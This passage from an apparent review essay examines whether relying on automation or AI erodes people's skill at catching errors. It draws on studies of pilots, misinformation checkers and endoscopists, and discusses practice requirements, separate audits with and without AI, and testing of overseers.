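Although the pilots were chosen at random, the groups differed in more than practice. The captains were 20 years older on average, had left flight school 20 years earlier and flew a much heavier aircraft. They had less practice because they had moved from short-haul to long-haul flying during their careers, so the difference in results could reflect age or aircraft as well as practice.

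Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, separated some of these influences by testing 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups: captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Fleet type predicted performance better than rank did, and recent practice predicted it better than total experience. This makes lack of practice a more convincing explanation. But nobody assigned pilots to fleets at random, and pilots on both fleets use automation, so the study is better evidence about practice than about automation itself.

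These results seem to conflict with Casner's finding that manual control survives. The different measures explain some of this. Casner's team counted only large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned height, while Haslbeck's team continuously recorded small deviations. A pilot can become less precise without making a large error. The fragile cognitive skills are probably more relevant to people who oversee AI, because checking an argument or a program is more like diagnosing a fault than holding an aircraft steady.

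### Does using AI make people worse at catching its errors?

Few experiments have tested this directly. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) reviews research on the closely related question of whether people who check claims with AI become better or worse at checking new claims without it.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) describes a four-week study in which people discussed news items with an AI. The AI helped them judge the items they discussed, but over the weeks they became less accurate on new items shown immediately afterwards, mainly because they got worse at spotting fake ones. About 27% of participants said they had become better at detection while their measured performance fell, so asking overseers to rate their own performance may be a poor safeguard.

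The study had no comparison group that went without AI for the four weeks, as Trattner notes. Boredom or harder items could therefore have caused the decline. The participants were also looking for false news, which may require different knowledge from finding a mistake in an AI's output.

Other experiments are more reassuring. Trattner describes a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues in which researchers detected no loss of skill after people made a series of decisions with AI help. In the patent trial, three months of AI use did not make lawyers noticeably worse at correcting the flawed draft. Neither result rules out harm in other settings, especially for beginners, since few junior lawyers took the test.

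A good experiment would measure later performance and the immediate benefit of AI separately. Suppose reviewers who have practised with AI catch 80% of errors with it and 60% without it. The 20-point difference is how much the tool helps them now, not how much skill they have lost. If reviewers who practised without AI also catch 60% unaided, practising with AI was no worse than practising without it. If they catch 70%, practising with AI left reviewers ten points behind, though both groups may have improved. Trattner recommends testing people after a delay and on new material, and including a group that gets no extra practice.

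Evidence is scarce partly because of what AI researchers study. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling. A keyword search would miss papers that use other terms, and much of the relevant research appears in medicine, psychology and education. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also describes the field evidence as limited to one contested observational study, a precedent from aviation and some small or correlational findings.

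### How much unaided skill do overseers need?

People who consider unaided skill essential point out that automated checks can fail. Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to show how a better automated checker could leave an organisation less prepared for such a failure. An hour of practice helps reviewers catch many more errors if the checker is poor, but adds little on a normal day if the checker is excellent, so an organisation that wants to keep costs down pays for less practice.

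In their example, the organisation with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it first fails. The organisation with the worst checker catches 86.8% while it works and 75.0% when it first fails. These figures come from assumptions, not measurements. On the same figures, the organisation with the best checker would still catch more errors overall unless the checker was out of action at least about 19% of the time. The case for unaided skill is therefore strongest where a single missed error could be disastrous, or where an error is especially likely during an outage.

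Retraining people after a failure may take too long. Gan and Gan give an example in which a team loses 10% of its capability each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To stay at the required level until then, the team must start about 37% above it (1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372). If the work needs ten fully capable reviewers, the organisation would have to start with the equivalent of nearly 14.

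In their letter about the Polish colonoscopy study, van de Sande and colleagues instead accept that people may shift their attention from tasks AI does reliably to other parts of the job, provided that institutions preserve the skills needed when AI fails. This is sensible if people do use their freed attention that way, but Casner's study of pilots gives some reason for doubt. The pilots reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with about 7% when they flew with the fewest aids. Institutions would therefore need to check what people do with the attention AI frees.

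A third view is that AI will help people oversee other AI, so oversight should be judged by how many errors people and AI catch together. Suppose an AI checker catches 90 of every 100 errors and a human reviewer looks for the other 10. A reviewer who catches 60% of those brings the total to 96, and one who catches 45% brings it to 94.5. The weaker reviewer therefore misses 1.5 more errors per 100 when the checker works, but 15 more when it doesn't. Measuring only unaided skill would exaggerate how many more errors are ordinarily missed when reviewers lose that skill.

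That calculation assumes that people are as good at finding the errors AI misses as at finding other errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) suggests that AI may help least with the errors it misses. It tested people on 122 questions about which an AI model had low confidence. One form of AI help raised their accuracy by about ten percentage points on average, but this average combines a gain of 17.4 points on questions the model had got right with a gain of only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong. The smaller gain could be due to chance.

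Adding a person doesn't always improve the result either. Riva and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when people outperformed the AI. How well people detect errors with the AI's help is therefore the right measure for normal operation, as long as researchers report it separately for errors the AI misses. If people are expected to take over during an outage, their unaided skill also needs testing.

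### Practice, audits and choosing overseers

Regular work without AI is the most obvious remedy for skill loss, and some industries already have similar requirements. Gan and Gan report that American nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. American airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days.

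A minimum amount of practice doesn't guarantee skill. The long-haul captains in the study by Haslbeck and colleagues averaged more than three landings a month, well above the American minimum, yet a quarter exceeded the licensing limits. The Polish endoscopists also worked without AI on some days, yet their detection on those days had fallen. What people practise matters too. Casner's pilots who had practised handling puzzling instrument readings managed the three faults no better than the others, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

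Reviewers can also miss more errors when they work without AI. If they catch 90% of errors with AI and 60% without it, working without it one day in 20 lowers the average to 88.5%, which means missing 15 more of every 1,000 errors. Reviewers could avoid most of these extra misses by practising on old cases with known errors, or by running the AI check after recording their own verdict. Both methods would also show them what they had missed. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend regular sessions without AI and structured tests of competence for trainees. Trainees need enough of this practice to learn the skill, which will probably take longer than refreshing it.

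Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately. Auditing only work done with AI can hide a decline in unaided performance. If a better tool raises assisted error detection from 80% to 88% while unaided detection falls from 60% to 50%, the organisation will see only the improvement. The two audits should use similar cases, ideally by randomly selecting which ones people check without AI. They should also record false alarms, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error.

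An organisation would need about 390 known errors in each of two audits to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of errors that reviewers catch. A large team could check that many between them, but a single reviewer probably couldn't. Audits can show that performance has changed, but the organisation would need a comparison group to find out whether AI caused it.

Testing potential overseers addresses selection directly, and works better than choosing people who say they rarely use AI. The results of a short test would still often be wrong. If one reviewer catches 60% of errors on average and another catches 45%, the weaker one will score at least as well about a fifth of the time on a test with 20 errors, but only about 2% of the time on a test with 100. Organisations would also have to repeat the test, because someone who was good at finding errors may no longer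 be after years of relying on AI.

Tests taken without AI can't correct automation bias, because people have no AI verdict to defer to. Overseers should also check AI output that contains planted errors, with the AI's verdict visible. Riva and colleagues report that interfaces designed to slow people down reduced overreliance on AI recommendations, although users liked them less. Such interfaces could help overseers whose skills are intact, but someone who never learned to recognise an error would still miss it, even with more time.
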